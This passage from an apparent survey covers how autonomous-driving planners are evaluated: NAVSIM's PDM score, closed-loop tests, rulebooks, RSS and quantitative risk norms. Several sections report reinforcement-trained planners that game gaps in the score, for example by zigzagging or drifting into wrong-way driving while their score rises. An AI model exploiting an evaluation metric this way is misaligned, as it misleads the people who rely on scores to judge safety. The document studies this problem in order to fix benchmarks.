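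Turns at junctions show how much the car's starting position matters. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, collected 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings. Four models with good NAVSIM scores completed 86% to 95% of turns on NAVSIM but only 9% to 68% in closed loop, depending on the model and simulator, even though the closed-loop rule for completing a turn was more lenient. Rotating the car by 4° as it entered the junction made one model fail 3 of the 17 turns it otherwise completed, and another fail 14 of 44. Correcting the heading of each plan, typically by less than 2°, rescued about half of the failed turns tested. So these models had nearly learned to turn, but NAVSIM never required them to recover from their own small errors.

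### What the PDM score overlooks

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, made the most detailed study of what happens to planners trained or selected on the PDM score. They describe scoring as a chain of steps:

S(u) = G(h(m(T(u))))

Here u is the planned path, T is its execution by a simulated controller and car, m measures the resulting motion, h turns each measurement into a subscore, and G combines the subscores. Different plans can become indistinguishable at several of these steps. G may omit a behaviour, a threshold in h may give different values the same subscore, or the controller may smooth away a difference before m measures it.

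NAVSIM calculates whether the car drives against oncoming traffic, but the original PDM score gives the result a weight of zero. Zhu and colleagues took paths that followed the correct lane and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speeds. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths in which both passed the gates, had the same marks for time to collision and comfort, and made almost equal progress. The shifted paths went an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic, yet the average scores differed by only 0.00002. If driving direction had been a gate, the difference would have been about 0.80.

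This shows only that the score permits wrong-way driving. To find out whether optimisation makes it more common, the researchers compared released planners before and after. In most cases the earlier version had learned by imitating human drives and the later one by reinforcement:

| Planner | PDM score | Direction compliance | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
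| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Heading jitter adds up the changes in how sharply the planned path turns from one half-second to the next, so it is zero for a steady curve and high for a zigzag. ReCogDrive-2B's jitter more than tripled. Its direction compliance fell by a small amount, which increased its shortfall from a perfect score by about two thirds. Qwen-Drive's direction compliance barely changed, and the difference may be due to chance.

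A planner can also exploit the omission without further training. TOAD repeatedly adjusts a planner's proposals to raise their predicted score. On difficult scenes, one round of search raised the PDM score of the top-ranked path by 0.008, while direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. When TOAD chooses a path, it also penalises discomfort and straying from the original proposals, so its direction compliance fell less than that of the top-ranked path.

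The comfort check has a pass threshold, so a gentle path scores no better on it than a rougher one that also passes. The check failed in only 410 of 291,504 cases (0.14%), and one of its six parts cannot fail because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. The researchers examined the 800 paths that DiffusionDrive's second version considered in each of 450 difficult scenes. In 274 of these scenes, several paths tied for the best score, with an average of 147 in the tie, and some of the tied paths zigzagged far more than others.

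The researchers found that the comfort mark in nuPlan was similarly insensitive. Reinforcement learning raised the overall closed-loop score of a planner called Plan-R1 from 0.855 to 0.889. Its average peak jerk along the road also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, with no clear change in the comfort mark. But both values are below 1 m/s³, the strictest of the comfort limits discussed earlier, so passengers would probably not mind the increase, and it is reasonable for a threshold to hide a difference this small.

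NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car, whose controller smooths the plan as it follows it. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the executed motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's plans, they removed at least 70% of the heading jitter, but the average score changed by less than 0.01.

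This isn't obviously a fault. Passengers feel only the executed motion, so a zigzag in the plan that the controller removes harms nobody. Zhu and colleagues accept that the benchmark hasn't failed when a planner and controller work well together. The risk is that the planner depends on one particular controller.

### The same planners with a different controller

To test this, the researchers ran five planners in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes. Each run lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half-second, while other traffic repeated its recorded movements. In one arrangement, NAVSIM's controller drove the simulated car. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan put it half a second ahead and gave it the speed the plan had there. These are the PDM scores before and after optimisation:

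| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

All five improved with the controller, but three got much worse with playback. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before training and 27 after. With playback, the number rose from 26 to 111.

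Because of replanning, a planner can get worse while each of its plans looks reasonable. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But after half a second a new plan replaced the old one, and its speed for the same moment was on average 2.2 m/s higher. The car therefore kept driving the fast part of each plan and rarely reached the slow part. In one scene it accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction. In the main comparison, new plans again raised the speed by an average of 2.2 m/s with playback, but by only 0.6 m/s with the controller.

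The researchers also made the trained Qwen-Drive follow its first plan for the full four seconds. Switching from the controller to playback then changed its score by only 0.005, which suggests that the losses depend on repeated replanning. The researchers have not established which feature of the plans causes the losses, but they think the controller may suppress variations that lower the score only in playback.

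The table can also be read more favourably. All five planners improved with the controller, which is the more realistic arrangement because no real car can jump to the position and speed in its plan. That supports the training, at least for cars whose controllers behave like NAVSIM's. It does not show that the planners drive better in general, because a carmaker may use a different controller. The scenes were also short, and the benchmark's developers had chosen them because another planner had failed on them.

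### Why NoRD improved

NoRD is the main counterexample. Its score rose, its direction compliance and heading jitter improved, and it kept its gains in both arrangements. How closely the simulated car followed the plan did not clearly change.

Zhu and colleagues point to the model's low starting score, which left more room for improvement. The low start was deliberate. In *NoRD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave the model only 80,000 examples to imitate, with no written reasoning, and left most of the learning to the reinforcement stage. Their first attempt at that stage raised the score by only half a point out of 100. Their method gave less weight to scenes in which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and most scenes were of this kind. Removing that weighting increased the gain to nine points.

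Most of the gain came from avoiding crashes and staying on the road. The share of scenes in which NoRD passed both gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while its progress in those scenes hardly changed. A planner that often leaves the road can raise its score a lot by learning to stay on it, which is a real improvement. NoRD finished at 0.846, below ReCogDrive-2B's starting score of 0.863, so it may not have reached the stage where such improvements run out and training begins to exploit gaps in the score.

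Another possible reason is that NoRD builds each plan from a fixed set of 2,048 half-second pieces taken from human driving, which may limit how strange the plan can be. Zhu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because nobody has trained the same planner with and without the restriction. Plan-R1 also uses a fixed set of pieces, and its heading jitter fell after reinforcement learning too. That fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because these two planners differ from the others in many other ways.

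### Adding terms to the score

The obvious remedy for an omission is to add the missing term, as NAVSIM's second version did with the extended PDM score. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, give it as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The gates NC and DAC and the terms TTC and EP mean the same as before. DDC is a gate for driving direction, set to 1 if the car never goes 2 metres or more against the traffic within a second, 0.5 if it goes between 2 and 6 metres, and 0 beyond that. TLC is a gate for traffic lights. LK fails if, outside junctions, the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for about two seconds. HC applies the comfort check to both the plan and the recorded seconds before it, and EC checks that two successive plans lead to similar motion.

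The new version also adds a second stage, which tests whether a planner can recover from small errors. The planner must plan again from views rendered in advance, at positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds and up to 2 metres to either side. The views closest to where the planner's first plan ended count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' results. Across 83 planners, a reduced form of this two-stage test accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. This is weak evidence about planners trained to maximise the new score, because the 83 were existing designs and variants of them.

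The extra terms do reveal problems. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with the extended score, ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDrive's from 0.029 to a statistically uncertain 0.003. On the full two-stage test, both ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive lost their gains, while NoRD's score rose from 0.178 to 0.257. These three planners all failed the check on successive plans much more often than before. ReCogDrive-2B's second-stage pass rate fell from 69% to 31%.

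Adding a term to the score can also protect the behaviour it measures. When TOAD searched for a high extended score, which includes driving direction, its direction compliance rose slightly instead of falling. But developers can add terms only for faults they have thought of, and writing a separate metric for each legal duty has the same problem.

New scoring rules can introduce new faults. One example is the rule that waives violations the human driver in the recording also committed. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule with a program that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other traffic. The program scored 79.6 out of 100, while the recorded human drives scored 74.0.

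The immediate cause was a numerical error that appeared with the software versions listed in NAVSIM's instructions. The simulated car left the planned path by a median of 7 kilometres, even when the plan was the human driver's own. The scorer therefore recorded the human as having left the road in almost every scene, and did not penalise any planner for doing the same. With a more stable calculation, the human drives scored 88.9 and the blind program 13.3.

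Wei and colleagues recommend running blind programs like this one on any benchmark meant to measure how planners respond to traffic. The check takes little effort, and a score that ranks a blind driver above a sighted one is broken. A benchmark can pass this check and still have the gaps that Zhu and colleagues found.

### Continuous scores and measures kept out of training

A continuous comfort score can replace a threshold, so that a gentler ride always scores higher. Zhu and colleagues tried three such scores. The second version of DiffusionDrive kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over the first, probably mainly because the new scores still measured the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

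Continuous marks can also penalise driving that is well within the limits. In the strictest of the three versions, the comfort mark is 1 minus the largest share of any limit that the car uses. If a car brakes at 2 m/s² against a limit of 4.05, and is no closer to any other limit, its mark is 0.51. With the PDM weights, this lowers the score by 0.082, about as much as losing a fifth of the possible progress. A parked car gets full marks, so training on this version would encourage the standing still that spoiled Bench2Drive's comfort scores.

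Another remedy is to keep some measures out of the target and use them only as checks. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show how this can be useful in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained planners on simulated scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle. Each scene had a twin with the same vehicle but no pedestrian. When they left the twins out of ReCogDrive's training, the share of scenes without a predicted collision rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but progress in the twins fell from 0.669 to 0.224 because the planner had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there.

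The choice of check matters, however. The same planner's rate of needless braking was 0.05, within the limit of 0.10 that the researchers had set for choosing between versions during development. Only the progress figure revealed the problem. Developers who use a check to choose between releases are also optimising for it, although more slowly than training would. They could withhold some measures from the engineers who make those choices, or replace the measures from time to time.

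Checking similarity to human driving doesn't reliably prevent gaming, even though the measure seems to cover everything at once. Qwen-Drive's training included a reward for staying near the human path, yet the planner still had the largest loss of the five in playback. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) also objects that a replay of the recorded drive gets the best possible mark by definition, so the measure equates driving like that person with driving well.

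### Training and checking in closed loop

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, advises treating open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators. The pedestrian study supports this. After open-loop training, AutoVLA's share of scenes without a predicted collision rose from 0.261 to 0.579, but when it drove through such scenes in closed loop, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of them, up from 36% before the training. ReCogDrive's closed-loop collision rate fell from 44% to 10% after the same kind of training, and the open-loop results gave no way to predict this difference between the two planners.

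Open-loop gains often transfer to closed-loop driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports a model whose closed-loop score rose from 0.90 to 8.02 after training only on open-loop tasks that targeted its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo which found that closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop errors within one family of models, but that the relationship did not hold between families. A developer can therefore rely on open-loop results more when making a larger version of the same model than when choosing between different designs.

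Developers can also train the planner in closed loop, so that it learns from its own mistakes. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lao Siji* with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, using a simulator called AlpaSim. The model's AlpaSim score rose from 0.377 to 0.907. It also improved on two simulators it had not trained in, from 0.182 to 0.460 on HUGSIM and from 11.2 to 49.4 on Odyssey. Part of the gain came from teaching the model to follow a route, which the original could not do, and 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes came from recordings that the team had also used in training. Even so, a high NAVSIM score would not guarantee results nearly this good. DrivoR, which had the highest PDM score of the models they compared, came fourth or lower on all three simulators.

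Developers can also end up optimising for a closed-loop score. In the turning tests, Gao and colleagues identified five models whose developers had trained them on one of the three simulators or reported results from it. On average, these models completed 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two. Some had not been trained on that simulator's scenes, but their developers may have chosen the version that scored best there. Testing on a simulator that played no part in development is a good precaution, as long as one is still available.

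Luo and colleagues tested three versions of ReCogDrive in a real car on a test track, using a dummy as the pedestrian. The original passed the dummy safely in one of five runs, and the version with open-loop training did so in four. The version with additional closed-loop training, which had the fewest collisions in simulation, did so in two. Five runs are too few to rank the two trained versions. The researchers suggest that closed-loop training may have improved the first step of each plan but made the later steps worse, because their simulator executed only the first step before the software made a new plan.

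## Combining explicit rules with aggregate targets

Some planners drove against traffic slightly more often after training on NAVSIM's original score. A developer could forbid that, but can't require the car to detect every pedestrian, because no perception system could comply. Most practical schemes therefore set rules for part of the driving task and permitted failure rates for the rest. They differ in which parts get rules, and in what the car should do when it can't obey all its rules at once.

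### Rules for every test and rates for the rest

Simulated testing produces far more results than people can review, so a program has to grade them. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, designed a grading scheme with two kinds of rule. The car must never break a prescriptive rule, and one violation in one test fails the whole system. A risk-based rule covers an outcome that must not happen too often, so a single test yields only a severity level, which the tester combines with others. They apply the two kinds to five criteria:

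| What the car should do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Cause no collision when others behave reasonably | Prescriptive |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Risk-based |
| Obey traffic rules | Prescriptive when others behave reasonably, otherwise risk-based |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | Risk-based |
| Behave considerately | Risk-based |

Myers and Saigol also considered comparing the car with a reference driver in every test. They rejected this because the regulator would have to build and verify its own driving algorithm, and developers might have to imitate it.

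For the risk-based rules, the regulator sets a rate λ, the most often per hour that any one kind of situation may lead to harm of a given severity or worse. If that situation arises e times an hour, the acceptable share of tests with such an outcome is

l = λ / e

Suppose the regulator tolerates one injury per million hours from vehicles cutting in, and a typical car encounters two cut-ins an hour. The limit is then one injury per 2 million cut-ins. A limit on near misses has to count near misses "or worse", because otherwise a car could meet it by crashing instead.

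The limit applies separately to each kind of situation, which is a weakness. If a tester splits cut-ins into those from the left and those from the right, each group gets the full limit, and the total harm permitted from cut-ins doubles.

Tests also often cannot settle whether a car meets a limit on rare outcomes. Myers and Saigol take a limit of one fatal crash in 10 million tests and imagine a car that completes 10 million without one. This would not show that the car is safe enough, because a car exactly at the limit would do equally well 37% of the time. They add that two fatal crashes would not show that the car is too dangerous. Three would not either, by the usual 5% significance threshold, because a car at the limit would have three or more 8% of the time. With zero to three crashes, the verdict depends on whether the regulator presumes the car is safe or unsafe.

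The number of tests also affects whether a car meets a prescriptive rule. A car that breaks a rule once in a million tests has a 90% chance of passing all of 100,000 tests and almost no chance of passing all of 10 million. Testing can therefore show only that a car didn't break the rule in the tests that were run, not that it never will, and a more thorough tester will fail more cars. Myers and Saigol treat any such failure as a design flaw and leave regulators to decide whether to accept systems with known flaws.

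They also leave most of the rules for others to write, including when a car may overtake a cyclist.

### Ranking the rules

A rulebook ranks rules by priority and gives each one a violation metric, a number that measures how badly a path breaks the rule. The software compares two paths on the highest rule first and moves down to the next only if the paths tie. Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in 2019, and Collin, Bilka and colleagues proposed using one as the specification for a planner in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (2021). Their example has three rules, from highest to lowest: keep a set clearance from other objects, stay in the lane, and reach the goal in zero time. No car can obey the last rule, but its metric is travel time, so driving to the goal ranks above standing still when the two tie on the higher rules.

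Suppose the car is behind a cyclist doing 15 km/h on a road with a solid centre line. The lane is 3.5 metres wide. The cyclist takes up the outer metre, the required clearance is 1.5 metres and the car is 1.9 metres wide, which adds up to 4.4 metres. The car must therefore cross the line by 0.9 metres to pass with full clearance.

| Path | Shortfall in clearance | Distance over the line | Time for the next kilometre |
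|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 240 s |
| Cross the line and pass | 0 | 0.9 m | about 72 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.9 m | 0 | about 72 s |

Squeezing past the cyclist ranks last because it breaks the highest rule. Following ranks above crossing the line on the second rule, so the third isn't used, and the car stays behind the cyclist until the line ends. In Collin and colleagues' own example, the obstacle is a parked car in a narrow lane, and the best path under the same ranking is to stop behind it indefinitely. They accept this as a logical consequence of the rules and advise developers who dislike it to revise the rules.

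Swapping the lower two rules would let the car pass the cyclist, but the car would then also cross a solid line on a bend to save one second. In a strict ranking, the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Rewriting the rule is usually better. In Britain, the Highway Code lets drivers cross a double solid line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less if the road is clear. If the lane rule includes that exception, crossing the line here is no longer a violation, so the car passes, though it would still wait behind a cyclist travelling at 18 km/h.

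Developers can also leave two rules unranked, which lets the software choose between paths that differ only on those rules. The same ranking applies in every situation, including unforeseen ones, which is an advantage over writing separate instructions for each. But a planner can use the ranking only if somebody has turned every rule into a metric, which raises the same problem of missing numbers as translating traffic law into logic.

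Developers who use ranked rules still need to measure performance once the car has real sensors. Collin and colleagues define the right behaviour for a planner with perfect information, but in practice every path has some chance of breaking the clearance rule. If overtaking has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking it and following has none, a strict ranking favours following, however long the delay. The developer must therefore decide which differences in risk are too small to count, which amounts to setting an acceptable rate. The ranking also doesn't determine how often the software may fail to find the best path. Collin and colleagues suggest counting violations of the top rules during testing, because these should appear long before serious incidents do.

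### Safety envelopes

A safety envelope is a set of limits, mostly distances, that the car must respect whatever its planner would otherwise choose. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017. RSS defines reasonable driving in formulas, and its developers proved that no collision would result if every road user kept to them. The formula that Elli and Weast recommended for left turns has the same origin. For one car following another, the minimum distance is

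d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the follower's speed and u the leader's, ρ is the follower's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate before responding. B is the hardest the leader might brake, and b is the braking that the follower is certain to achieve.

When two cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the follower covers 15 metres before it responds and 120 metres while braking, and the leader stops in 56 metres. The follower therefore needs a gap of 79 metres, more than three times the 24-metre minimum in the cruise-control standard. The gap falls to 39 metres with b = 6 m/s² and to 19 metres with b = 8 m/s². The proof is valid for all three distances, provided that the follower can brake at the assumed rate. If a developer chooses b = 8 m/s² and the car cannot brake that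 hard on a wet road, the 19-metre gap is unsafe even though the proof is correct.

IEEE 2846 (2022), a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers these assumptions. It lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that a safety model must at least consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, but does not set the values. Developers or regulators have to choose them, preferably from measurements of how people drive.

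One objection is that worst-case values make the car a poor road user. A motorway lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour at 30 m/s has one vehicle every 60 metres on average. If a car keeps 79 metres clear, other drivers will pull into the gap, and the car will have to drop back each time. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren raise this objection against formal methods generally in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*. They also raise the opposite objection, that a system can be unsafe if it assumes that other people follow the rules. For example, if the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the last term of the formula falls to nearly zero and the follower needs 135 metres.

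Myers and Saigol point out that good drivers also reduce the risk of crashes that would be somebody else's fault. For example, they avoid stopping just after a blind bend, even though the drivers behind have a duty not to hit them. RSS does not seem to require such foresight. Collin and colleagues object that RSS also gives no way to resolve conflicts between traffic laws. Its formula needs the distance to the vehicle ahead, so it gives no protection from a vehicle that the perception system has failed to detect.

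A safety envelope is most useful as one check among several. Driving software can use it to reject a plan that leaves too little room to stop, and testers can apply it to any recorded moment. Developers still have to measure how often its assumptions fail and how much harm results.

### The quantitative risk norm

A developer can also start from the total harm and work down to the rules. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Skoglund and colleagues (2020) proposed dividing harm into classes by severity and setting an acceptable frequency for each class. The developer then defines types of incident, such as a slow collision with a pedestrian, and assigns them to the classes. The limit on each type of incident becomes a safety goal, replacing the goals that engineers using ISO 26262 derive from individual hazards.

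One attraction is completeness. Nobody can list every hazard on an open road, but Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue that the possible losses don't depend on how the system works, so a developer can list the main ones and put the rest in a category called "other". Every loss then belongs somewhere in the budget, although this doesn't help anyone estimate how often unforeseen hazards will cause losses.

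Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues give a norm for collisions with pedestrians in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022):

| Impact speed | Minimum average time between impacts |
|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours |

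If 100,000 cars each drove 400 hours a year, this norm would allow 400 impacts a year in the slowest class and one every 25 years in the fastest.

A developer can turn these limits into a rule about speed. On urban roads with a 70 km/h limit, Krook and colleagues assume that a car has to deal with a pedestrian in the road once every 10,000 hours. In their example, a car driving at 60 km/h has a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h. That gives one such impact every 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 hours, five times the rate the norm allows. The car must therefore drive more slowly on those roads until its developers cut the probability to 1%. The car's own speed limit is an explicit rule that a tester can check at any moment, but it is derived from an aggregate target and will change as the braking improves.

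### A worked failure budget

Suppose the norm allows one serious pedestrian impact per 100 million kilometres, and the car meets a pedestrian for whom it must brake once every 10 kilometres. It has 10 million such encounters in that distance and may fail in one of them, if every failure causes a serious impact. The budget is

10 / 10⁸ = 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter.

The main detection system fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and a backup fails in 1 of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, which exactly meets the budget.

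Now suppose that 1% of the detection failures also disable the backup, perhaps because low sun blinds both cameras. The probability becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

or about eleven times the budget. Neither component has become noticeably less reliable, so separate tests of each would probably not reveal the problem. A better backup would hardly help. Even if it never failed on its own, the shared failures would still use ten times the budget. The developer would have to remove the shared cause or cut detection failures to about 1 in 110,000.

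Independence is also hard to show by driving. To show with 95% confidence that the backup fails in at most 1 in 1,000 of the cases where detection has already failed, engineers need about 3,000 detection failures in which the backup works every time. If detection fails once in 10,000 encounters, they need 30 million encounters, or 300 million kilometres. They could test the whole car against the 10⁻⁷ budget in the same distance. Splitting the budget reduces the driving needed only if engineers can provoke detection failures on a test track, or have good physical grounds to believe that the two systems fail for different reasons.

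Krook and colleagues describe a method that does not require component failures to be independent. They first aim for a computer-checked proof, without probabilities, that the car never hits a pedestrian if certain assumptions hold. These are that the sensors locate a pedestrian within a set error, the planner brakes fully whenever waiting longer would make it impossible to stop in time, the brakes deliver nearly the deceleration requested, and pedestrians move no faster than a set speed. Each component is then allowed to violate its assumption with a certain probability. If the total allowance is 1%, the developer might give 0.6% to sensing, 0.1% to planning and 0.3% to braking. An impact requires at least one violation, so its probability cannot exceed the sum of these allowances, even if the failures are related.

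The drawback of this safety is that each component must meet its share without credit for a backup. The 1% is enough for the slowest impacts on a road where a pedestrian appears every 1,000 hours, but for impacts above 40 km/h the norm allows only one failure in a million. That stricter figure applies to the sum unless the developer can show that failures mostly lead to slow impacts. The example also uses simplified models and assumes that the proof exists. Krook and colleagues offer no way to check the assumption about pedestrians on real roads, where a scooter rider might exceed the set speed.

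Budgets can also differ between conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, divides a permitted failure rate for emergency braking among conditions, weighting each by how often the car meets it. Suppose 90% of the pedestrian encounters above happen by day, with an allowance of 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, and 10% at night, with an allowance of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. The average is still 10⁻⁷, but a pedestrian faces eleven times as much risk per encounter at night as by day. A regulator who finds that unacceptable needs a separate limit for night.

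### BMW's framework

BMW used a scheme of this kind to develop, release and win regulatory approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives itself in traffic jams but may ask the driver to take over. Werling and colleagues set the overall target as a positive risk balance, meaning that per hour of driving, the system must cause fewer injuries than human drivers at each of three severity levels, with an added safety margin. Unlike Waymo's published rates, their injury rates include only crashes that the system causes. They explain the method with simplified numbers, so the figures below are not BMW's actual results.

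For each hazard, the engineers accept the risk, change the product, or write a safety requirement. In the paper's examples, a tree falls just in front of the car so rarely that it would cause 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries an hour even if the car never reacted. That is 0.4% of the human rate for severe and fatal injuries, so the engineers accept the risk. Automatic lane changes would need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors seem able to achieve, so they remove that feature.

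The third example gets a requirement. The vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car must avoid it too. This happens once every 50 hours, and a car that didn't react would kill somebody one time in ten. If the engineers allow 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour from this hazard, the permitted failure probability is

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one encounter in 2 million. The written requirement is simply that the system shall avoid the collision. A tester can use it to judge a single run, while the number determines how often the car may break it.

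Testing the whole car to that level would take about 2 million successful encounters. If the sensors fail independently, the two-out-of-three vote described earlier reduces this to about 2,450 encounters in which no sensor misses. The earlier illustration gave about 1 failure in 90,000, which is 22 times the allowance. Werling and colleagues apply that illustration to this hazard but misprint each sensor's failure estimate as a tenth of what their formula gives, which would make the car seem to comply.

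Independence is doubtful here as well. The obstacle is a stationary car, and radar and lidar both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the braking distance. The engineers therefore draw a network of how the uncertain quantities depend on one another, estimate each link from fleet data and track tests, and simulate the encounter many times with random values.

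In the example, the first design causes about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour from this hazard alone, more than seven times the human rate for all hazards together. According to the simulation, the main cause is the car's speed. Lowering its top speed would make the system much less useful, but in the fleet data, such obstacles appear when the next lane is congested. The engineers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They have used statistical analysis to derive a new explicit rule that a programmer can implement and a tester can check.

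The framework assigns no probability to software failures caused by programming errors, because there is no widely accepted way to estimate how often they will happen. The engineers instead follow the development practices that ISO 26262 prescribes. After release, a team reviews every time a car brings itself to a safe stop, in case the engineers have missed a hazard, and BMW can switch the system off on stretches of road where such stops cluster. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing as expected, but they publish no crash rate, so outsiders cannot check whether the predicted risk was right. A motorway traffic jam is also an easier test of the approach than a city would be.

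### A competency test and a crash rate

An outside tester usually can't inspect a car's sensors or divide a failure budget among them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment that needs no knowledge of the car's internal workings. Researchers led by a University of Michigan group designed it with two parts, one that sets a pass mark for specific skills and one that estimates an overall crash rate.

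The first part resembles a driving test. For each skill, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, the tester generates cases of varying difficulty. In the cut-in test, difficulty depends on how hard the car must brake compared with how hard human drivers brake in recorded traffic. The tester leaves out trivial cases and cases where no car could avoid a crash. If the car collides even once in the remaining cases, it is judged to lack the skill.

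A car that passes every case has the skill at a stated level of confidence, such as 95%. That figure depends on assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues assume zero chance of a hidden failure near a passed case. The 95% therefore reflects how well the cases cover the range of possibilities, and is not direct evidence that failures are rare.

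The second part puts the car in simulated traffic for whole trips. Because crashes are rare, the simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers more common than they really are and corrects for this afterwards. Each trip x gets the weight

w = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. If a manoeuvre that happens once in a million trips appears once in a thousand, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is then correct on average, provided that the model of ordinary traffic is right. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, but the researchers had tuned the simulator to match real crash statistics. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that each dangerous manoeuvre is realistic.

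Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving stack. It passed 6 of the 14 skills they tested. These are some of the results:

| Skill | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 0% | Pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 2.6% | Fail |
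| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 46% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left across its path | 56% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 79% | Fail |

Figures of 2.6% and 79% receive the same verdict, although the second problem is more urgent. Neither figure shows how often the problem would occur on the road, because the test deliberately includes more of the hard cases. Software can also pass despite driving poorly, since a pass requires only that the car avoid collisions. Autoware overreacted to most of the vehicles that cut in, and it followed the vehicle ahead much more cautiously than people do. The researchers report this behavior separately.

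In about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator counts bumps at under 5 mph, many of which human drivers would never report, but these could not explain such a large difference. The true rate might well be higher, because the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, which it would normally have to detect with sensors. They note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result doesn't show how often those systems would crash.

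The laps also exposed faults that would be hard to find with separate tests of each skill. At one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a path around a car that had edged in and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in particular positions. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped at a green light for a car facing a red one, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights.

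Autoware also crashed repeatedly because it did not slow for drivers who entered a roundabout without giving way. Autoware had the right of way, so the other driver would be at fault under a priority rule, but the crash rate still includes those collisions. The failed roundabout test showed the same weakness, which makes it much easier for developers to know what to fix.

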